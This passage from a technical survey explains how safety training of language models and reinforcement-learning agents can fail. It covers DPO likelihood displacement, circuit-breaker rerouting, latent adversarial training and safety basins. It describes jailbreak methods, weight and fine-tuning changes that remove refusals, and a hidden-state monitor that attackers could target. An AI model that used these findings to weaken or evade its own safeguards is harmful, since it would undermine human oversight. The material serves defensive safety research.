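| Log probability of the harmful answer | −5 | −10 | −8.1 |
| Gap | 4.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the refusal | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
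| Probability of all other answers | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

In outcome A, most of the refusal's probability has moved to answers that are not in the training pair. These may be differently worded refusals or differently worded instructions for making a poison.

DPO also keeps pushing for a long time. The strength of its push depends only on how far the gap has grown, not separately on how likely the harmful answer is. In outcome A, the harmful answer is about 150 times less likely than before, but the push is only 15% weaker.

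Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out when an update makes the preferred answer, here a refusal, less likely. Each answer has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises its log probability fastest. DPO moves the weights along the refusal's gradient and against the harmful answer's. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the harmful answer's gradient is longer, the update can lower both probabilities. Suppose the refusal's gradient has length 1, the harmful answer's has length 3, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. For every 0.5 units that the refusal's log probability falls, the harmful answer's falls by 7.5, so the gap grows by 7.

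### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They produced both kinds with one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings, such as "yes". When they trained a smaller model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

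This happens because of how a model stores words. Every word has a vector (a list of numbers), and its logit is the product of this vector and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer one word to another moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the first measures how negative the word is. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). Moving the hidden state by this amount lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, but raises that of "Yes" by 4. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both, because the subtraction cancelled out the negativity that "No" and "Never" share.

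Whole refusals can cancel in the same way. Razin and colleagues took two chatbots that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to train them to refuse more. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every request. A refusal counted as better than any other answer, and if both answers were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose between them. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on unseen test requests fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, so training mostly pushed one refusal down in favour of another.

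### Predicting displacement and filtering the data

Razin and colleagues derive a score that identifies such pairs before training. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the words of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

The score is high when the two sums point in similar directions and H⁻ is at least as long as H⁺. This closely matches the condition Jian and colleagues found for gradients. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset. In tests on general preference data, groups of pairs with higher scores always led to more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

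Long rejected answers raise the score because they add more terms to H⁻, so Razin and colleagues corrected for length and then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. After training on these pairs, the chatbots refused more often than before. Keeping all pairs and adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but it worked less well than filtering. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but with more than that, refusals fell again.

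Filtering therefore discards at least 85% of this dataset. Someone building a new dataset can avoid much of that waste by pairing each refusal with a compliant answer, since such pairs tend to have low scores. Pairs of two compliant answers are no safer than pairs of two refusals, and training on either type alone made both chatbots refuse less.

### The squeezing effect

Pushing against an answer that is already very unlikely causes a related problem. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls it the squeezing effect and traces it to the softmax. With a learning rate of 1, a push against an answer lowers its logit by 1 minus its probability. It also raises every other answer's logit by that answer's probability, so the most likely of these gets the largest increase. The table compares one such push against a rare harmful answer with one against a common harmful answer.

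| Answer | Harmful answer rare: before | After | Harmful answer common: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest other answer | 70% | 80% | 42% | 60% |
| Second | 20% | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Third | 9.9% | 6.2% | 6% | 6% |
| Harmful answer | 0.1% | 0.02% | 40% | 21% |

When the harmful answer is common, pushing it down lowers its probability and leaves the less likely alternatives about as probable as before. When it is rare, it has almost no probability to lose, and the likeliest answer gains 10 percentage points while the others become less likely. This may do no harm for a plain harmful request, where the likeliest answer is usually a refusal, but for a jailbreak prompt the likeliest answer may be another harmful one.

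In a small experiment, Jian and colleagues trained a model on right and wrong answers to 11 × 12. They left the model's most likely answer out of the training pairs, but it still became more probable. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where it makes a model's answers less varied. The penalties in Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiments kept answers varied, probably because the wrong answers a model writes itself are rarely very unlikely.

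One remedy is to fade out the push once an answer has become unlikely enough. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's part of the loss by a gate:

gate = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the typical probability of a word in the rejected answer (the geometric mean). The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. It never falls below 0.007, so training always pushes the rejected answer down at least slightly.

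The table gives their results for a small model, Pythia-410M, as changes in log probability. Cal-DPO is an earlier method that steers the gap towards a fixed target.

| Method | Gap | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.5 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |

DPO produced by far the largest margin between preferred and rejected answers, but it made the preferred answers about 150,000 times less likely. The gate prevents this drop, but it leaves the rejected answers much more likely than DPO does. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, so limiting the growth of the margin may matter most. The experiment used general preference data, and a rise in the preferred answers' probability does not show that a model is harder to jailbreak.

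Other remedies change the starting point or the update. Ren first trains the model to imitate both the rejected and the preferred answers, so that the rejected answers are less unlikely when DPO begins. This would be uncomfortable when the rejected answers are harmful, and in Mouiche and Bahi's test it did not stop the preferred answers from becoming less likely. Jian and colleagues add a penalty whenever the rejected answer's gradient is larger than the preferred one's. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly where the loss curves most sharply, and uses a training method that avoids those regions.

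### Rerouting harmful hidden states

Many different prompts can lead a model to the same harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues therefore target the model's hidden states as it writes that answer. Their main method, representation rerouting, changes the model's weights so that these states no longer lead to the harmful answer. Users can't switch this change off as they could a filter such as BarrierSteer, but they can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model.

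The method needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training, and the loss compares their hidden states:

loss = a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × |r − r′|

For harmful text, h is the original hidden state and h′ the new one. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The first term turns harmful states away from their original direction and stops at 90 degrees. For text in the retain set, r and r′ are the old and new states, and the second term keeps them close together. At the start of training, a gives the first term its full weight and b, the weight on the second term, is zero. By the end, a has halved and b has risen to equal it. Training took 150 steps, or about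 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The table shows how often two chatbots complied with harmful requests.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting | Mistral-7B | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| Reply starts with a harmful opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the prompt | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prompt rewritten by another model | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
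| Optimised numerical input instead of words | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten settings | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

The largest improvement on Llama-3 is against harmful openings, which defeat refusals that depend only on the first few words of the answer. Rerouting still acts because the harmful text itself triggers it. General ability fell by less than 1%. Refusals of ordinary requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

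### What makes rerouting work

The circuit breaker set must produce the harmful internal states that training is meant to change. Llama-3 already refuses harmful requests, so a harmful request followed by a harmful answer may not produce those states. Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the set, which reduced the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3 from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests. Without those refusals, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but the model became less capable.

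The choice of loss also mattered. Zou and colleagues tried pushing harmful states towards random directions instead of just away from the original one. On Llama-3, two versions of this failed to train, and attacks still succeeded 9.7% of the time against one that worked. On Mistral, attacks succeeded less often with random directions (2.8% and 6.1% of the time) than with the cosine loss (7.0%), but the model lost some ability. The cosine loss therefore balances safety and usefulness better, though it is not the most robust choice for every model.

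To see how far the protection extends, they divided the harmful answers into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model resisted attacks well in its own category, and its resistance in other categories depended on how similar they were to its training data. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Rerouting needs training examples of every broad kind of harm, though not of every attack.

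The loss pushes harmful states away from their original direction without specifying where they should go. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and in so many dimensions almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to the original. In practice, the model usually begins to write meaningless text. Zou and colleagues suggested steering harmful states towards a refusal or towards the signal that ends a reply, but left this to later work.

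Meaningless text is fairly safe in a chat, but less clearly so for an agent, which could break down halfway through a task. Zou and colleagues tested a simpler case, in which an agent received a harmful request and had to begin its reply with the name of a tool. Rerouting cut the share of harmful requests the agent carried out from 82% to 14%.

### Giving harmful states a common place to go

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, add two requirements to the rerouting loss. The new harmful states should be close to each other, and they should be far from the states of harmless text. Their method uses a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

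loss for a harmful state = max(0, distance to the harmful centre − distance from its original position + m)

The harmful centre is the average of the new harmful states in the current batch, and m is a distance margin. If a state is 2 units from the centre and m is 4, the push continues until the state is at least 6 units from its original position. A matching loss keeps harmless states near their original positions and away from the harmful centre.

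RepBend, an earlier method, also gathers the harmful states together, but its distances can grow without limit unless the trainer stops in time, whereas the triplet loss stops pushing states apart once the margin is reached. Simko and colleagues also trained a version with harder examples, which they made by adding a small network that distorts the hidden states until the model writes harmful text.

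They attacked versions of Llama-3-8B by optimising numerical input, trying six settings for each of 41 requests. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of the six settings worked.

| Method | Success according to HarmBench | Success according to StrongREJECT | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Rerouting | 90% | 29% | 75% |
| RepBend | 73% | 39% | 49% |
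| Triplet loss | 66% | 12% | 74% |
| Triplet loss with harder examples | 76% | 5% | 75% |

HarmBench and StrongREJECT are tests that use automatic judges to decide whether a reply is harmful. The version with harder examples gave harmful replies to only 2 of the 41 requests according to StrongREJECT, but did worse than the plain triplet loss according to HarmBench. The two judges disagree so much because HarmBench's tends to go by a reply's opening words, even if the rest is nonsense.

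Changes in format or language also affected the triplet loss less than rerouting. Simko and colleagues rewrote harmful requests and answers with random capital letters or in five other languages, and measured how far each method moved the hidden states. In the worst case for each request, the triplet loss moved the hidden states of the rewritten text on average 80% as far as those of the original, compared with 63% for rerouting.

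A common centre is still only a partly safe target for harmful states. Its position depends on where those states end up during training, and nothing in the loss makes it produce a refusal. Simko and colleagues hoped that grouping the states would produce uniform replies, such as refusals or warnings, but they warn that their models may still become incoherent when they mistake a harmless request for a harmful one.

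### Training the model to refuse under internal attack

Latent adversarial training names the destination explicitly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps. First, an algorithm looks for a small change δ to the hidden states of a harmful request that makes a harmful answer likely and a refusal unlikely. The size of δ may not exceed a limit ε. The model then learns to refuse despite that change, with the loss

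−log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer)) + loss on ordinary requests

Both probabilities are computed with the attack applied. The intended margin, ε, is how far someone can move the hidden states before the model stops refusing. This margin is not guaranteed, because the search may miss a more effective change of the same size.

This loss avoids both problems with DPO. It includes the refusal's probability, so a wider gap cannot make up for a less likely refusal. In the earlier example, where the refusal's log probability fell from −0.1 to −2, the DPO loss improved from 0.69 to 0.55, but the first two terms of this loss would rise from 0.11 to 2.0. The push against the harmful answer also weakens as that answer becomes unlikely, which has much the same effect as Mouiche and Bahi's gate. At a probability of 1%, the push is about a hundredth as strong as at 50%.

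Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training alone on Llama-3-8B with a version that added attacks on both the input and the hidden states. Training with the added attacks cut the success rate of harmful openings from 13.5% to 6.8%, and that of prompts rewritten by another model from 14.3% to 3.3%. The general knowledge score also fell, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two kinds of attack. On Llama-2, training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, an older method that optimises attacks in ordinary text.

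The attack used in training has to target harmful answers specifically. When it was designed only to prevent refusals, the trained model was much weaker against harmful openings and computer-optimised prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the better version of the training.

### How a tester can find the destination

A low success rate for attacks does not reveal whether a model has moved to a refusal, to nonsense or to a harmful answer that the judge failed to recognise. A tester can find out with four checks:

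1. Record the log probabilities of refusals and harmful answers separately, before and after training. If the gap has grown but the refusals have become less likely, probability has gone elsewhere.
2. Draw many complete replies to each harmful request and sort them into refusals, other safe replies, harmful replies and nonsense. This shows where the probability went.
3. Repeat this with the first part of a harmful answer already in place. A model with a safe destination should return to a refusal, as after recovery training. A model that has only been pushed away is more likely to produce nonsense or a different harmful answer.
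4. Do the same with harmless requests that look harmful. Nonsense here means that the push also affects legitimate users.

The tester should use a judge that considers the whole reply, because a compliant opening sentence can be followed by either usable instructions or nonsense. The tester should also read the cases on which two judges disagree.

Zou and colleagues' examples also show rerouting in the hidden states. Once it took effect, their cosine similarity with the original states dropped, and they often became much larger. This happened while the model was still reading a plainly worded harmful opening, but with a disguised drug name it happened only after Mistral had begun to write. The loss doesn't specify what should replace a harmful answer, but a monitor can watch for these changes, stop the reply and show a refusal message.

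Zou and colleagues also tested monitoring without rerouting. A small network read the hidden states of the ordinary Llama-3 model and replaced the reply with a refusal as soon as it detected harm. Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time on average, compared with 3.1% for rerouting and 32.6% for the unprotected model. The attacks were not designed to evade the monitor, so an attacker who targeted it would probably succeed more often.

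## Measuring the margin and comparing methods

A low failure rate in an ordinary test shows only how a system behaves under that test's conditions. To find its margin, a tester has to make the conditions worse until the system fails. This works for both robot arms and chatbots, but the results are in different units.

### A procedure for finding the failure point

1. Name the unsafe set and a failure criterion. "The arm touches a pillar" defines a single failure. The tester also has to decide in advance how many failures are too many, such as 5% of runs.
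2. Choose a disturbance that can grow gradually and that the system may meet in use. For a robot, this could be stronger noise, wider obstacles or weaker brakes. For a language model, it could be a longer harmful opening or a larger change to the weights. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists ordinary causes of such changes, including hardware faults and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. If someone may try to break the safeguard, the tester should look for the most damaging disturbance of each size.
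3. Start at zero and increase the disturbance until the system meets the failure criterion. Record the first level at which this happens, because a system can fail at one level and pass at a higher one. If it never fails, the largest level tested is a lower limit on the margin.
4. Repeat the test with new training runs, new tasks or requests, and new random disturbances, and report the lowest failure point as well as the average. If nine trained arms tolerate 20 extra millimetres of pillar and the tenth tolerates 2, the average of 18 hides the one that matters most.
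5. Measure usefulness without the disturbance and at every level. A robot that stands still never hits anything, and a model that writes only nonsense gives no dangerous instructions.

### What each method's margin measures

| Method | Margin | Unit | How to measure it | Where it lies | Needs continued training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for failure | Value margin | Reward | Return of the best safe action minus that of the best unsafe one | Policy | Yes |
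| Warning zone or barrier term | Distance margin | Steps or metres | Smallest clearance in test runs | Policy | Yes |
| Constrained training | Slack | Unit of the limit | Limit minus average cost | Policy | Yes |
| Shield or safety filter | Buffer around the unsafe set | Metres, or risk per action | Add errors to the filter's model until a violation occurs | Outside | No |
| Safe exploration with SafeOpt | Allowance for uncertainty | Score | Predicted score minus the threshold | Outside | No, but it shrinks as data arrive |
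| Refusal and recovery training | Refusal depth | Words or tokens | Lengthen a harmful opening until the model stops returning to a refusal | Policy | Yes |
| DPO | Gap between refusal and harmful answer | Log probability | Record both log probabilities separately | Policy | Yes |
| Rerouting and latent adversarial training | Room around the hidden states | Distance or angle | Enlarge a change to the hidden states until a harmful answer appears | Policy | Yes |
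| Any method that trains a network | Weight margin | Change relative to the size of the weights | Enlarge a change to the weights until safe behaviour fails | Policy | Yes |

"Yes" in the last column means that further training on something else can erode the margin unless that training includes the safety signal. If the weights don't change, the margin needs no upkeep. A shield keeps its margin however the policy changes, as long as the shield stays on.

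### Why the units do not convert

In the lava grid, how much each tile of distance reduces the robot's risk depends on how slippery the floor is. Each tile divides the risk by nine if the robot slips 10% of the time, and by 99 if it slips 1% of the time. The floor's slipperiness may change after training, and the conversion from distance to risk would change with it.

Other pairs of units cannot be converted into each other. The walker on the cliff edge and the constrained robot show that a policy can have a huge value margin, or plenty of slack, without keeping any distance from danger. A deep refusal also doesn't imply a wide weight margin, since fine-tuning could still undo Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

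To compare two methods, a tester should therefore apply the same disturbance to both. For example, the tester can have a penalised robot and a shielded one cross the same grid, make the floor gradually more slippery, and record the slip rate at which each robot starts falling into the lava in more than 1% of runs. The comparison is fair only if the two robots are about equally good at their task to begin with, since the slower one might simply be keeping away from everything.

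### The safety basin

A network with billions of weights can change in billions of directions, so its weight margin is hard to picture. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, explored it by randomly changing the weights of four open chatbots from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and added a multiple α of it. An α of 0.1 therefore changes each layer by a tenth of the size of its weights. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no typical refusal phrase.

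All four models stayed about as safe as the original until their weights had changed by a certain amount, and then their safety dropped almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights a *safety basin*. Its width differed between models, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion one. Scores on algebra, history and foreign policy questions changed more gradually.

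The model can still work after its safety collapses. At an α of −0.25, Llama-2 solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but began to write a tutorial on creating computer viruses. At +0.25, it still refused to write the tutorial but muddled the arithmetic. A tester therefore has to try both signs of α. Beyond about 0.4 either way, the replies turned into nonsense, which a search for refusal phrases wrongly counts as harmful. Scoring the replies with a separate judge model, Llama Guard 2, gave a basin of similar shape.

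The basin also depends on the prompts. When Peng and colleagues tested jailbreaks that other researchers had designed against the original weights, some slightly altered models were much safer than the original. The prompts were probably fitted to the exact weights. An attacker could design new prompts that work on many altered versions, so a tester who reuses old jailbreaks may overestimate the margin.

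### The VISAGE score and its limits

Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (highest possible harmfulness rate − measured harmfulness rate)

The average covers values of α spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, along three random directions. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a model scores 1 if it gives no harmful answers at any of these points.

An average can hide where the failures occur. The table gives invented harmfulness rates for two models at five sizes of change.

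| Size of change | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Model A and Model B get the same score, even though Model A is safe as released and stays safe up to a change of 0.2, while Model B answers 38% of harmful requests before any change.

The published definition also averages only over points where the harmfulness rate is below its maximum. Read literally, it would give a model with rates of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 a perfect score of 1, because it excludes the two complete failures. A tester should include those points.

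The first problem also occurs in real models. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on ordinary instructions, with and without methods for preserving its safety. The table gives VISAGE scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | VISAGE | Harmful replies with unaltered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.1 | 24.7% |
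| Vaccine | 28.8 | 19.3% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 3.4% |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 56.1 | 1.5% |

The score ranks the four versions correctly, but it puts Vaccine and SaLoRA only 3.3 points apart, even though one gives almost six times as many harmful replies as the other.

Peng and colleagues also propose VISAGE as a forecast of how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning, but their evidence is thin. Llama-2 and Vicuna had VISAGE scores of 85 and 73, and after training on ten harmful examples they answered 85% and 89% of harmful requests. The scores put the models in the right order, but with only two models that would happen half the time by chance, and Llama-2 still answered most harmful requests despite its higher score. Elsewhere, the same paper gives Vicuna's score with its default settings as 77 instead of 73.

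Scores from different papers are not comparable. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 57.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B after fine-tuning on a random fifth of the instruction dataset, while the earlier paper reports 21.1 for the same dataset. The cause of the gap is unclear because the later study used 100 random directions, adjusted the range of α to each model and trained differently. Within the later study the score was informative, falling from 78.5 to 57.0 with fine-tuning while the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%.

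The score also depends on the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Removing it cut an early Mistral model's score from 74 to 21 without any change to its weights. A useful report therefore includes the system prompt, the range of α, the harmfulness rate at zero change and the size of change at which the model first fails, alongside any average.

### Why random directions mislead

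As with hidden states, a random direction in a space of billions of weights is almost exactly at right angles to any particular direction. For a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.00001. A random change half as large as the weights therefore moves the model along any one dangerous direction by only about 0.000005 times the size of the weights. A model can tolerate very large random changes because they move it so little in the directions that would harm it.

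Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured along two chosen directions instead. The alignment direction runs from the base model, before safety training, to the finished chat model. The harmful direction is the change that fine-tuning on harmful examples produces. The table gives the largest relative change each model could undergo before it became unsafe.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
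|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The basin is long in one direction and very narrow in another. Peng and colleagues' steps of 0.05 would be too large to measure any of the margins in the harmful column.

Yang and colleagues' measurements are more convincing than their explanation. They argue that changes at right angles to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones, because harmful fine-tuning moves the model almost exactly at right angles to it. However, their figures show that random changes are also nearly at right angles to it, and models tolerate those easily. Something more specific must explain why harmful fine-tuning is harmful.

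Ordinary fine-tuning also moves the weights systematically rather than at random. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and tracked how far its weights moved along two danger directions, obtained by training on harmful answers. The weights drifted steadily along the danger directions but barely moved along a safety direction. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fast early part of the drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. A model can apparently lose much of its margin before its behaviour clearly worsens.

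### Looking for safety in a fixed part of the network

Several recent studies looked for a fixed part of the weights responsible for safety and did not find one. Finding one would let a tester disturb just that part and a designer protect it.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They identified the strongest directions in the weight change that safety training had made. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the full change raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part along the strongest half of the directions raised them to 65% and 1.69. Skill and harmfulness rose together across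 the tests, so the directions seem to matter for learning in general. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping patterns in the models' hidden states.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for locating a "safety region", which pick out individual weights, neurons, whole layers or parts of a fine-tuning update. They ran each method with ten sets of harmful requests. If the region is a property of the model, all ten sets should identify the same one. They could not reproduce the method that selects layers. For the other three, they divided the number of components shared by all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. This ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and 0.01 in one case.

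This measure is strict. Suppose a true region of 100 weights exists, and the region found with each set of requests contains 95 of them plus 5 wrong ones. The ten regions would then have about 60 weights in common out of 150, an overlap of only 0.40, so the moderate figures do not rule out a shared core. Li and colleagues got a more informative result when they removed the components that also mattered for ordinary tasks. For the method that selects neurons, the overlap on Llama-2 fell from 0.62 to 0.16, so much of the original overlap probably reflected general ability. Li and colleagues present their results as a test of consistency and do not deny that the methods have worked in particular settings.

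A tester who suspects that a region of a model's weights is important for safety can compare the effect of disturbing it with the effect of disturbing randomly chosen weights. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by disturbing the weights it ranks as most important for safety and, separately, an equal share of random weights. The tester should also measure the model's usefulness in both cases, since damage to important weights can harm everything the model does.

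Bach and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their curvature study. They measured how improbable a set of harmful texts was under six models before and after fine-tuning, and the correlation between the two was between 0.77 and 0.995. For ordinary text, it was between −0.06 and 0.55. They conclude that the structure behind safe behaviour survives fine-tuning and that a method can restore the behaviour. But a correlation doesn't measure shifts that affect all texts equally. If every harmful text became a thousand times more likely, the correlation would be 1, even though the model could be far less safe.

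Nobody therefore has a reliable list of weights or directions to test, so the tester has to search each model for dangerous directions.

### Average and worst-case margins

Suppose a model tolerates a relative change of 0.3 in 99 directions and 0.01 in one. Its average margin is 0.297 and its worst-case margin is 0.01. Which one matters depends on the source of the disturbance. The average is informative for rounding errors and hardware faults, because they are not targeted at the weakest direction, although the lowest few per cent of results are more informative about rare failures. The worst case matters for attackers, who aim at the weakest direction, and for fine-tuning, which can drift towards it even when harmless. The same distinction applies to a drone, which may face random gusts or an opponent who chooses when to push it.

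The two margins also need different methods. Random sampling estimates the average, and more samples make the estimate more precise. The worst case requires a search. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a simple one as part of a defence. It calculates the direction in which a small change to the weights makes harmful answers more likely fastest, and moves the weights a set distance ε that way:

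new weights = old weights − ε × (gradient of the loss on harmful answers / its length)

The defence uses this step during training, but a tester can use it to measure the margin by raising ε until the model fails. The best direction may change along the way, so a search that recalculates it after every small step is stronger. Such a search is a form of fine-tuning, and many researchers report how many training steps an attack needs instead of a distance.

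A search can only show that the margin is no larger than the smallest harmful change it found. A better search may find a smaller one, so the report should state which search the tester used and how long it ran.

### How many clean trials support a claim

Often a test finds no failures at all. This does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials in a row without a failure would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean trials, the limit is

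1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Peng and colleagues used 80 requests at each point of the basin, so even a result with no harmful replies is compatible with a true rate of one in 27. They tested the unaltered models on 520 requests, and Llama-2 gave one harmful reply, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 0.9%. A company whose model receives a million harmful requests a day would need about 3 million trials without a harmful reply to show that the model gives fewer than one a day.

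The rule assumes that trials are independent and resemble the situations the claim is about. Ten rewordings of one request are not ten independent trials. If the model always picks its most probable word, repeating a request adds nothing, because the reply will be the same. The tester also cannot pool results from different levels of disturbance. Twenty levels with 80 clean trials each support a limit of 3.7% at each level, not the 0.2% that 1,600 clean trials at a single level would give.

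Training runs need to be counted separately from test drives. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with a filtered car, none of five training runs on a task produced a violation. The filter's design gives further reasons to trust it, but statistically, five runs without a violation are consistent with up to 45% of training runs producing an unsafe car, however many test drives each car completed.

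## Testing the margin in situations unlike training

A system can keep a wide margin in training and lose it in use. Researchers call a difference between the two settings a distribution shift. It can take three forms, and each needs its own test:

- The world changes. The system faces a longer task, moved obstacles or weaker brakes, while the unsafe set stays the same.
- The boundary moves away from the signs by which the system learned to recognise it. A harmful request may come in unfamiliar wording, and a harmless one may contain alarming words.
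- The system misjudges which side of the boundary it is on. It may have learned not to attack real companies, for example, and wrongly conclude that a company is fictional.

### When the world changes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, includes an early test of the first kind. An agent learns to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over a lava lake, and is then tested with the bridge one square higher or lower. Two standard algorithms mastered the original layout but mostly failed in the new ones. They had trained on only one layout, so they could succeed in training by repeating a fixed series of moves, without learning to avoid lava.

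Making a task longer can remove a safety margin. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, trained a policy to drive a cart to the right while keeping the pole on top within about 9 degrees of upright. Training runs lasted 200 steps, and the policy was 100% safe in tests of that length. In runs of 1,000 steps, it still moved the cart well, but its safety score fell to almost zero.

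The same policy scored 100% at both lengths behind a shield, which allowed an action only if a backup controller could still steady the pole afterwards. A likely reason for the difference is that training never penalised the policy for leaving the pole in a bad position at step 200, whereas the shield checked at every step that the backup controller could recover. The cart did not travel as far with the shield.

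The near-zero score is hard to interpret. Bastani defines the score as the share of visited states that are safe. The first 200 steps of a long run should be as safe as the original test, so the score should be at least 20% under that definition. The reported figure may instead be the share of runs that were safe throughout.

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) moved the obstacles instead in *ShieldNN*. A simulated car had to follow a curved road past stationary pedestrians, and a filter corrected its steering when the car came too close to them. They tested three policies with the pedestrians placed as in training, then with each pedestrian shifted at random, typically by a metre or two. The table gives the rate of collisions with pedestrians over 200 runs per setting.

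| Training | Filter in the test | Usual positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians, no filter | Off | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| No pedestrians, no filter | On | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | Off | 8.5% | 34% |
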